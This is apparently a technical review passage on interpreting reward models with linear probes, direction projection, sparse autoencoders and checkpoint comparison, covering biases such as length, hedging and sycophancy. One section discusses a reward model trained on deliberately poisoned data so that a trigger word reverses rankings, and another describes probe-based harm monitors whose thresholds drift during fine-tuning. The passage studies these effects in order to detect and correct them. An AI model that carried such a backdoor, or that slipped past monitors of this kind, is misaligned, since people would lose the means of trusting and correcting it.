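Huo and colleagues, who gave the mitochondria example about RM-Mistral-7B, built a benchmark called MRMBench that uses probes to test what a reward model has captured. It covers six factors. The harmlessness labels come from the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. Each training set has 10,000 to 15,000 answers, and each test set has about 1,000. An easy version merges the original grades into two classes, and a hard version merges them into three. For each factor, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its final hidden state.

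The table gives accuracy on the easy version for three reward models, each followed by a comparison model of similar size without preference training. The bottom row is inferred from the published scores.

| Model | Harmlessness | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Complexity | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
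| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (comparison) | 80.4% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 89.1% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 74.5% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (comparison) | 68.6% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 85.2% | 63.2% | 68.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B (comparison) | 68.7% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 88.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
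| Always guessing the commoner label (inferred) | 54.5% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 72.6% | 74.4% |

Repeated scores in Huo and colleagues' full results suggest that some of their classifiers give every answer the same label. Eleven reward models from several families score exactly 90.9% on complexity. Seven score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, and none scores higher. A classifier that always predicts one label would produce identical scores like these, and it would score well because the classes are so imbalanced. In the complexity training data, 12,016 of 13,875 answers are labeled "basic". This could explain the gains over the comparison models, which Huo and colleagues take as evidence that reward models capture human preferences in their hidden states.

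If the inferred row is right, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has the highest average, beats a constant guess by 33 points on harmlessness, 3 on helpfulness and 1 on correctness, but doesn't beat it on the other three factors. Most of the comparison models do worse than a constant guess, so a reward model can beat its comparison model just because its classifier defaults to the more common label.

Weak probe training may be part of the problem. Each classifier makes one pass through the data in batches of 128, or only 75 to 115 updates, at a learning rate of at most 0.00005. On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B scores 28.2% on correctness, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three classes. The correctness probe for that model does not appear to have worked, so MRMBench leaves the mitochondria question open.

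The benchmark also keeps the correlations in its source data. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are strongly correlated in HelpSteer, so a probe that accurately predicts correctness ratings may be detecting general helpfulness instead.

MRMBench scores do track how well reward models train a policy. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of data, and optimised the same policy against each. The resulting policies' win rates correlated at 0.89 with the reward models' scores on MRMBench, 0.78 with those on RM-Bench and 0.34 with those on RewardBench. With only ten models, the gap between the first two correlations is too small to show which benchmark is the better predictor. And since more preference data may well improve both the probe results and the policies, the correlation with MRMBench isn't evidence that the reward score uses the six factors.

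Another of their methods groups the hidden states of labelled answers into clusters, measures how far a new answer's hidden state lies from each cluster's centre, and treats a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that cluster's factor. But a short distance doesn't show that the score uses the factor, because the distance doesn't involve w. Moving h at right angles to w changes its distance from the centres but not the score. The method may still be useful for spotting unusual answers. Skipping the answers far from every centre during reinforcement learning raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

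### Removing a direction

To find out whether the score uses a direction, a researcher can remove it and score the answers again. For a probe p of length one, projection subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along p:

h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

At α = 1 nothing is left along p, and smaller values remove only part of it. If there are several probes, the researcher first makes them perpendicular to one another. With a linear head, the same result comes from leaving the hidden states alone and editing the head, because

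w · h′ = (w − α (p · w) p) · h.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct reward models in this second way, which adds no computation when the model scores an answer.

A two-dimensional example shows what projection can cost. Let correctness move the hidden state along c = (1, 0) and length along ℓ = (0.5, 0.87), at 60° to it. The head is w = (2, 0), so a unit of correctness earns 2 points and a unit of length earns w · ℓ = 1. A short correct answer at (1, 0) scores 2. A wrong answer three units longer, at (1.5, 2.6), scores 3 and wins. Removing ℓ changes the head to

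w′ = (2, 0) − 1 × (0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87).

Length now adds nothing to the score. The wrong answer scores 0 and the correct one 1.5, so the ranking is right, but the credit for correctness has also fallen by a quarter. In general, projection subtracts (w · ℓ)(ℓ · c) from the credit for correctness. This amount is zero if the length and correctness directions are at right angles. It is negative if they overlap positively and the head penalises length, so removing length then raises the credit for correctness.

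The loss in the example is avoidable, because the head (2, −1.15) also gives no points for length but keeps the full 2 points for correctness. However, the researcher must also know the correctness direction to find this head, and its longer vector amplifies noise in the hidden state. The table uses the same starting head, w = (2, 0), and varies the angle between the two directions.

| Angle between correctness and length | Credit for correctness after projection | Length of the head vector that would keep the full 2 points |
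|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 2.3 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 10° | 0.06 | 11.5 |

At 0° the two factors share one direction, and no linear head can reward one while ignoring the other.

Removing a badly fitted direction can do more harm than leaving the bias in place. Suppose correctness and length are again at right angles, and the head gives them 2 points and 1 point per unit. Removing the direction found by the faulty probe, which measured length + 0.8 × correctness, cuts the credit for correctness by almost two thirds, to 0.73, and turns the 1-point credit for length into a penalty of 0.59.

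### Length, hedging and position in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues applied difference-of-means probes and projection to five real reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training recipe but have different base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth is a Llama 3.1 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a much smaller network.

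To test length, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from Llama 3.1 8B and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The length probe is the difference of means between the padded and unpadded correct solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after they removed that direction.

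| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model had no ability to judge these solutions, and its 83.7% came from length. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lose 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is long. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Projection closes most of the gap in three of the four models but has little effect on the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B.

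Length may not fully explain the penalty. Padding a solution to nearly three times its length makes it repetitive and may introduce errors, and only the correct solutions went through the rewriter. On RewardBench 2, by contrast, the same four newer models all give higher scores to longer answers. Removing the maths-based direction slightly strengthened this correlation, which rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in the AllenAI model. In the DeBERTa model, which had the usual bias towards longer answers, removing the direction reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

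The hedging test covered four question sets: multiple-choice versions of GSM8K, MMLU exam questions, trivia questions with plausible wrong answers, and a mix of BigBench reasoning tasks. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. Removing the hedging direction reduced the average penalty to close to zero.

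Removal also changed when the models preferred a direct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the options correctly and 98.6% when it didn't. After removal, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The gap between them looks like sensible caution on questions the model gets wrong, but part of it may be a selection effect, because a high score for the direct correct answer both makes the model count as right on that question and helps the answer beat its hedged version.

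The direction seems to capture more than one stock phrase. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found 257 pairs on which the original and corrected models disagreed, and had GPT-5.1 rate each answer's uncertainty from 1 to 10. The answers the corrected models preferred averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for the others.

A related experiment shows the kind of loss in the 60° example. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the rank correlation between the level a model favoured and whether it could answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half (α = 0.5) left it unchanged, so those directions evidently also held useful information in that model.

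Results were mixed for position, meaning where the correct option appears in a list. In the DeBERTa model, the standard deviation of accuracy across options A to D fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 on the maths questions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it didn't fall on any of the four question sets.

These edits mostly preserved general accuracy. Removing the length direction lowered RewardBench 2 scores by at most 2.2 points, and the correction also carried over to best-of-64 selection. Neither result rules out the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, in which optimisation shifts to a factor that the edits did not remove.

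### Sycophancy and model style

Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as low-complexity biases because removing linear directions reduces them. They classify sycophancy and model style as high-complexity biases that resist this removal.

To test for sycophancy, they added a user's suggested answer to each question. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, the rate of accepting a wrong suggestion ranged from 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa). They then removed a direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On the BigBench questions, this lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the model's acceptance of correct suggestions, on questions it had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the AllenAI model on the maths questions, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6%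 to 88.7%, and acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Model style is how closely a text resembles the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured it by comparing the probability of each of 4,800 responses under one language model with its probability under a panel of nine others. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The measure doesn't control for quality, so the reward models may favour this text because it is better.

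They also tested the split in a way that doesn't involve the score, using iterative nullspace projection. This method fits a linear classifier with weight vector v, removes its direction by multiplying every hidden state by

P = I − v vᵀ / (vᵀ v),

and then fits a new classifier to what remains. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which applies the method to the scores of successive checkpoints, repeats this until the classifier does no better than guessing the commoner label. Fein and colleagues removed one direction and compared the classifiers before and after. Their measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the five reward models.

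| Factor | AUC before removal | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy (accepting wrong or correct suggestions) | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Fein and colleagues read these results as independent support for their two classes, but the results for model style don't fit. In four of the five reward models, its AUC drops to about 0.54 after one removal, much like position's. Length, supposedly the simpler bias, can still be read in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B with an AUC of 0.77. Position in the same model again shows that what a probe can read may differ from what the score uses. One removal lowers its AUC from 0.89 to 0.51, but projecting out the position probes reduced the bias in the scores only from 17.2 points to 16.0 on the maths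 questions.

### Does resistance to projection mean entanglement?

A bias can survive projection for reasons other than entanglement with something useful. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy survives because of such entanglement, writing that agreement with the user is "co-linear with useful signals" in the reward models' hidden states.

Whether editing a reward model reduces a bias can depend on the direction chosen. *BiasReducer* edits reward heads along the covariance between the hidden state and a learned measure of the unwanted attribute. This raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on average. With the same attributes and reward models, editing along another plausible direction, taken from the network that had learned the measures, raised accuracy by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. A researcher who had tried only the second direction might have concluded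 that all these biases resist editing.

The sycophancy probe contrasts agreement with disagreement, so it captures agreement in general, and removing it will probably suppress good and bad agreement together. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found the same problem when steering a chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a direction built from the same contrast. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement still occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. Some of that difference may come from subject matter, because most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs.

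*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) fitted a separate direction for each kind of agreement and found that the directions diverge in the later layers, with a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, so removing one would hardly affect the other. These results come from language models that write answers, and training a reward model could bring the directions closer together.

A bias may also occupy several directions. Liu, Bo and colleagues built a benchmark that pairs good answers with flawed ones of the same length, and removed three or four directions from each of eight reward models. Accuracy at rejecting sycophantic answers rose by 6 to 25 points in all eight. But a third of the sycophantic pairs test whether a model detects missing caveats, which is close to the hedging that one direction handled well. In the model with the largest gain, accuracy on those pairs rose from 21% to at least 68%,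 so they account for most of its improvement. Accuracy on untargeted flaws fell slightly in three of the eight models.

Conversely, a bias that disappears after one projection may still be entangled. If politeness and formality share a direction, removing that direction removes both, and a second classifier will find neither. The AUC figures for length, uncertainty, position and style indicate how many directions each factor occupies, but not whether those directions also contain something worth keeping.

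The sycophancy row comes closer to testing entanglement because it holds agreement fixed and measures how well a classifier separates justified agreement from unjustified. An AUC near 0.5 means that this classifier found almost nothing a linear head could use. The AUC was 0.49 for the DeBERTa model and 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Across the five models, those with a higher AUC also tended to accept fewer wrong suggestions (rank correlation −0.9). Five models are too few to establish the pattern, but it is what one would expect if the score is limited by the information available to the linear head.

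For a model near 0.5, the next step is to fit a more flexible probe to the same hidden states and a linear probe to earlier layers. If the flexible probe succeeds, the top layer contains the distinction in a form that a linear head cannot use. If the linear probe succeeds only on an earlier layer and the flexible probe fails, the network has lost the distinction before the head, and editing w cannot restore it.

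## Using sparse autoencoders to separate mixed factors

A probe only finds factors that a researcher has thought to label. If a reward model gives lower scores to answers with web links, but nobody has labelled answers for links, no probe will show it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns thousands of directions, called features, from hidden states and represents each state as a sum of just a few of them.

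Its encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(W h + c), ĥ = m + Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and W, c and m are fitted along with the directions. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises errors in rebuilding the input. The second penalises every active feature, so most activations end up at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Because few features are active at once, there can be many more features than dimensions, so the method can in principle recover factors stored in superposition.

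With a linear reward head on the same layer, the features also divide up the score. Substituting h = ĥ + e, where e is whatever the decoder failed to rebuild, gives the gap between answers A and B:

r_A − r_B = Σ (zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)) (w · dᵢ) + w · (e_A − e_B).

With invented activations, the gap of 2.15 between the two mitochondria answers might break down like this:

| Feature | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score per unit (w · d) | Contribution to the gap |
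|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy production in cells | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | +2.40 |
| Long explanatory paragraph | 0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | −0.75 |
| Closing offer of further help | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Not rebuilt by the decoder | | | | +0.70 |

Few researchers would have listed closing offers as a factor. About a third of the gap remains unexplained (last row).

### From features to tested hypotheses

A researcher encodes both answers in many pairs with the autoencoder, subtracts one answer's feature activations from the other's, and ranks the features by their effect on the score. The researcher then names the top features by reading the texts that activate them, and suppresses those features to see whether the score changes as expected. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 blog post by Riggs, applies these steps to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters that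 was trained on HH-RLHF. The autoencoders covered six layers, with about 32,000 features each.

Riggs started from the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps. The middle of a network has no fixed w to multiply by, so Riggs used the gradient of the score instead, estimating each feature's effect as roughly its activation times the gradient along its direction. This estimate narrowed each set of 32,000 features to 300. Riggs then suppressed those one at a time and rescored the text, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every feature that way.

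One feature was active on the words "I don't know". Suppressing it raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score did not change because the feature was inactive there. Other features responded to parts of web addresses, and made-up links scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake.

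A finding like this may be traceable to the preference data. A commenter on Riggs's post counted 940 HH-RLHF training pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://", and 199 in which only the chosen one did. The penalty for links therefore probably came from the preference data, but it is a poor rule even there because it gets those 199 pairs wrong.

Some researchers rank features by how much more active they are in chosen responses than in rejected ones. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in how often each feature is active, and *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar contrast. These rankings find features that correlate with the labels, whether or not the reward head uses them, so they are better suited to examining the data than to examining the model. Shi and colleagues used 32 safety-related features to find preference pairs whose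 labels seemed to favour the less safe answer. When they retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model without the worst-scoring 4% of pairs, its accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% when they removed a random 4%.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2025) makes the ranking exact by building the features into the reward model. Its model, SARM, attaches the reward head directly to the feature activations, so the score is r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ, with no unexplained remainder. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 for a version with a randomly initialised layer of the same size in place of the trained encoder.

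Sparse autoencoders may not be better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common and editing a few to check. Another commenter pointed out that AI developers already work this way and found length bias without autoencoders. Riggs replied that an edit often changes more than intended (for example, shortening an answer may remove its final full stop), and that comparing activations before and after the edit shows which other score-relevant features changed. This advantage is plausible, but Riggs did not compare the two approaches.

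### Detecting and correcting preference instability

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests whether sparse features separate factors that raw hidden states mix. A reward model is unstable on a pair of responses if it reverses a correct ranking after a change that preserves their content and doesn't affect which one people prefer. The study uses three kinds of change. One rewords the parts of each response that the score is most sensitive to. Another adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. The third inserts a trigger word into the prompt, and works on a model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

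To detect a changed pair, the researchers averaged the activations over each response's tokens, took the absolute difference between the two averages, and gave it to a small classifier. They did the same with raw hidden states. They also tried two corrections, described below the table. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, with ranges covering four reward models. The researchers tested the trigger word only on the poisoned model.

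| Change | Correct rankings reversed | Detection accuracy, raw states | Detection accuracy, sparse features | Restored by suppression | Restored by learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 31–53% | 51–56% | 92–95% | 26–44% | 21–65% |
| Added phrases | 27–76% | 69–79% | 94–98% | 25–61% | 81–100% |
| Trigger word | 93% | 54% | 93% | 95% | 21% |

The large gap in detection may not come from better-separated factors. Sparse features are computed from the hidden states, so they cannot contain information that the hidden states lack. However, the encoder applies ReLU to each token before averaging, while the raw states are averaged directly. Two tokens with values +1 and −1 have the same average as two tokens at zero, but after ReLU the averages are 0.5 and 0. The study's other baselines, a linear probe and a classifier on principal components, also lose this information. A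 random encoder with the same ReLU would be a fairer comparison.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing, since it was trained to distinguish pairs reworded by GPT-4o from untouched ones. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy on one Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, still well above the 53.5% from raw states. Adding rewordings that did not reverse the ranking to the negative examples would show how much of the remaining signal reflects instability.

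One correction suppresses the 200 features whose activation rises most after the change. The other leaves the hidden states unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of the features to the score. This sum is trained to restore the correct ranking on changed pairs and to stay near zero on unchanged ones. Suppression works on the trigger word, which activates a concentrated set of features. On rewordings, its effect doesn't seem to depend on which features are suppressed. In the poisoned model, suppressing the selected features restored 35.4% of the reversed rankings, and suppressing 200 random ones restored 34.8%. For added phrases, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%, so selecting the features did make a difference.

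The learned correction handles added phrases best. In one model, it restored 68.7% of the reversed rankings when the phrases were absent from the correction's training, compared with 81.3% for familiar phrases. But some of those reversals may not be errors. In one example, a warning that the response "may be harmful or misleading" followed the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. A reader who didn't know the date might reasonably take that warning seriously.

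### Fixing the names in advance

Features are usually named after training, but *BiasReducer* chooses the names first and trains features to match them. The seven attributes it names are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. The autoencoder learns from differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses, and reserves one feature for each attribute.

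Two training signals give a reserved feature its meaning. The length feature, for example, must track the difference in word count across natural pairs more closely than any other feature does. It must also rise when a language model rewrites an answer to be longer and fall when the model rewrites one to be shorter. The hedging feature has only the first signal. One more reserved feature absorbs changes that all the rewrites share, so they don't contaminate the named features.

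The correction applies the earlier linear projection to the reward head w, with strength λ. For each attribute, the projection direction is C, the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's feature z across ordinary responses. The covariance between the score and z is w · C. Setting λ = 1 makes this zero, so the score no longer varies linearly with z on those responses. Values above 1 reverse the preference. For each attribute, the method uses the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on ordinary held-out preferences by at most two points.

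For each new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the score covaries with their features and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits, without using human preference labels. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench, another test of superficial biases. Fine-tuning the same models with a procedure based on RRM raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

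The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the hardest to interpret because people preferred the shorter response in every pair. A head that only penalised length would get a perfect score. The length edit for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, used λ = 1.5 on this set, which is past the point of neutrality. The two-point limit on lost accuracy offers some protection against overcorrection, but adding pairs in which the longer answer is better would test for it directly.

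The results of a training experiment are more reassuring, because the edit shortened answers without lowering their quality. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before reinforcement learning, 331 after training against the original RM-Mistral-7B, and 285 after training against the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. With a Llama policy, the edit also shortened the answers but left quality unchanged.

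For the same Qwen3-1.7B reward model on both datasets, the method ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench's hard pairs and length first on Arena-StyleConflict. This fits the definition of reliance on a stated distribution, but it doesn't show that reliance differed between the datasets, because when factors are uncorrelated, a factor's covariance with the score is its reliance times its variance. Suppose a score gives one point per unit of length and one per unit of sycophancy. If length has a variance of 4 and sycophancy 1, length ranks first. If length's variance is only 0.5, sycophancy ranks first, although reliance on each is unchanged. Arena-StyleConflict's construction favours a high rank for length, because one response in each pair is at least 1.3 times as long as the other.

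The ranking is therefore a guide to which factor moves the scores most on a given dataset, which helps in choosing a correction. When the edit that did best on the source data was instead used for every dataset, the single-edit gains fell by 5.6 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.0 on JudgeBiasBench but barely changed on RM-Bench.

### Split, merged and misnamed features

An autoencoder often splits one factor across several features, so suppressing only one of them understates how much the model relies on that factor. Riggs found a feature for repeated text and another that responded to punctuation after repeated text. In one example, suppressing both evened out the scores of several repetitive answers, but a gap remained across a wider set of prompts. Even suppressing the five strongest web-address features together did not remove the penalty for links. Researchers can reduce the problem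 by suppressing related features as a group, and should report how much of the score gap remains.

Merging is more troubling for a study of entanglement, because the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose length and confidence have directions at right angles and are always active together, each with strength 1. Two separate features have a total penalty of 2λ. One feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same hidden state with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. An autoencoder trained on text in which long answers are always confident therefore tends to learn a single "long and confident" feature, even if the reward model can represent the two separately. Training on more varied text helps, and conflict pairs, such as long hedged answers and short confident ones, can show whether a learned feature follows length, confidence or both.

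The names given to features can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name SARM's features from the passages that activated them. It labelled one feature "ethical considerations" and reported no clear exceptions, but one of the three passages printed with that label is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Agreement between people and GPT-4o doesn't rule out such errors. Shi and colleagues found that the two gave identical safety-relevance ratings to over 80% of 500 features, but both had read the same activating passages, so their ratings could agree even if a feature also responded to unrelated text.

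The labels used to find features can also mislead. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) defines "good reasoning" as text with a reward of at least 2 and "bad reasoning" as text with a reward of at most 0.5, and notes that the good texts are longer. A feature that separates the two groups could be tracking length, or whether the solution was finished. To test whether a feature's name is accurate, a researcher can write new matched texts with and without the named property, and check that the feature responds only to the texts that have it. *SteerRM* (2026) starts from pairs like these, which differ in format or style, and suppresses the features that respond to the difference.

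Better benchmark scores cannot replace this test. When *BiasReducer* removed the training signal from natural differences, the average correlation between the reserved features and their attributes fell from 0.55 to 0.17, but the edits still gained 7.1, 13.7 and 2.8 points on the three benchmarks. Even with full training, the sycophancy edit alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 4.4 points, although those pairs differ in correctness and style and hardly involve flattery. The covariance C includes anything that tends to accompany an attribute in ordinary responses, so a sycophancy edit may also remove some credit for formatting or length.

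The decoder also fails to rebuild some of the information. Riggs's autoencoders did worse on later layers, the ones closest to the score. An autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well overall with a poor set of features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. On real language models, versions with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). SARM's 5.2-point loss with a random encoder suggests that training the features does matter for reward models, but any claim about a feature set should come with a random baseline.

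Poor reconstruction probably explains a side effect in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Suppressing features lowered Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B's RewardBench 2 score from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%, with nearly the same loss whichever set of features the researchers had selected. Their method replaces the whole hidden state with its reconstruction before suppressing anything, and they had trained the autoencoders only on HH-RLHF dialogues. With the features selected for rewordings of those dialogues, accuracy on maths fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while accuracy on safety rose slightly. Scoring the reconstructions with nothing suppressed would show how much of the loss comes from the autoencoder itself. A gentler edit subtracts only the selected features from the original state,

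h′ = h − Σ zᵢ dᵢ (summing over the selected features),

and leaves everything the decoder missed in place.

Supervised features avoid some of these problems but can't reveal unexpected factors. BiasReducer's seven attributes, for example, would not have revealed the penalty for web links. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the same pairs recovered those attributes poorly, with an average correlation of only 0.26 between each attribute and its closest feature. This comparison puts unsupervised methods at a disadvantage, because the autoencoder had only 128 to 256 features, while Riggs's had 32,000. The two approaches work best in sequence. An unsupervised autoencoder can suggest that links matter. A researcher can then write pairs with and without links, measure the effect on the score, and add links to the list of factors for probes and supervised features. The same set of features can then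 serve as a fixed reference for comparing checkpoints.

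## Comparing checkpoints to see what moved

When a reward model comes to rely more on a factor during training, the score alone can't show whether the reward head changed, the hidden states changed, or both. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the head is w = (1, 0), and one more unit of confidence in an answer moves the hidden state by p = (0.6, 0.8). This raises the score by w · p = 0.60. At a later checkpoint, the same extra confidence raises it by 0.96. The head may have turned to (0.8, 0.6), since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, or it may have stayed the same while p moved to (0.96, 0.28).

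| What changed | Credit for confidence | Credit if the early head scores the later states | Reading of a probe kept from the early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Head only | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Direction of the factor only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The last two columns distinguish the explanations. If only the head has turned, putting the early head back restores the old credit of 0.60, and a probe along the old direction gives the same reading as before. The bottom row shows that the two effects don't add. Each change alone raises the credit by 0.36, but both together raise it by only 0.34, because the head and the factor turn towards each other and go past the point where they align.

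### Running the comparison

The texts must stay the same at every checkpoint, so that any difference comes from the model. A researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose controlled pairs for each factor, including conflict pairs, and divide them by prompt into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, with extra ones near the start, where much of the change may happen. Include the model before its first update. A randomly initialised head makes the first scores meaningless, but the first hidden states are still a useful reference.
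3. At each checkpoint, score every pair and save the hidden states that the head reads.
4. Fit a probe for each factor at the first checkpoint and keep it frozen. At every later checkpoint, apply the frozen probe and also fit a new one on the same fitting pairs.
5. On the test pairs, compare the two probes' accuracy, the score's reliance on each factor, and the rankings that flipped, using the paired test for flips described earlier.

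Comparing reliance across checkpoints requires rescaling it first, because Bradley–Terry training tends to enlarge all score gaps. Measured reliance on length, for example, may double only because every score gap has doubled. Dividing reliance by the standard deviation of each checkpoint's scores on the test pairs removes this effect.

The results then point to one of four conclusions:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Reliance on the factor | Conclusion |
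|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Unchanged | The factor is still readable in the same place |
| Works | Works | Changed | The score weighs the factor differently |
| Fails | Works | Either | The factor's direction has moved |
| Fails | Fails | Near zero | The factor is no longer linearly readable at this layer |

The "near zero" in the bottom row holds because any factor that shifts the average score of a linear head is at least weakly readable at the top layer. A clear effect on the score in that row would therefore mean something is wrong with the refitted probe.

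A frozen probe can still work, though less well, after the direction it measures has moved a lot. In the worked example, the confidence direction turned by 37°, yet the old probe still picks up 80% of the signal. If confident and hedged answers had been three standard deviations apart along the probe, and the noise is the same in every direction, its AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore worth reporting as well.

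Estimation noise can look like movement too. A difference-of-means probe averages over pairs of answers, and the two answers in a pair differ in many ways besides the chosen factor. If these other differences are ten times as large as the factor's effect and point in random directions, two probes fitted at the same checkpoint on separate sets of 100 pairs will be about 60° apart. With 1,000 pairs each, the angle is about 25°. The angle between checkpoints means little without this same-checkpoint angle as a baseline.

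A probe's threshold can stop working even when its direction still does. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the readings for harmful and benign answers both drifted down during fine-tuning until the harmful ones fell below the fixed threshold, although the two groups remained separable. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so comparing AUCs avoids mistaking this drift for a loss of separability.

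### What happens to frozen probes

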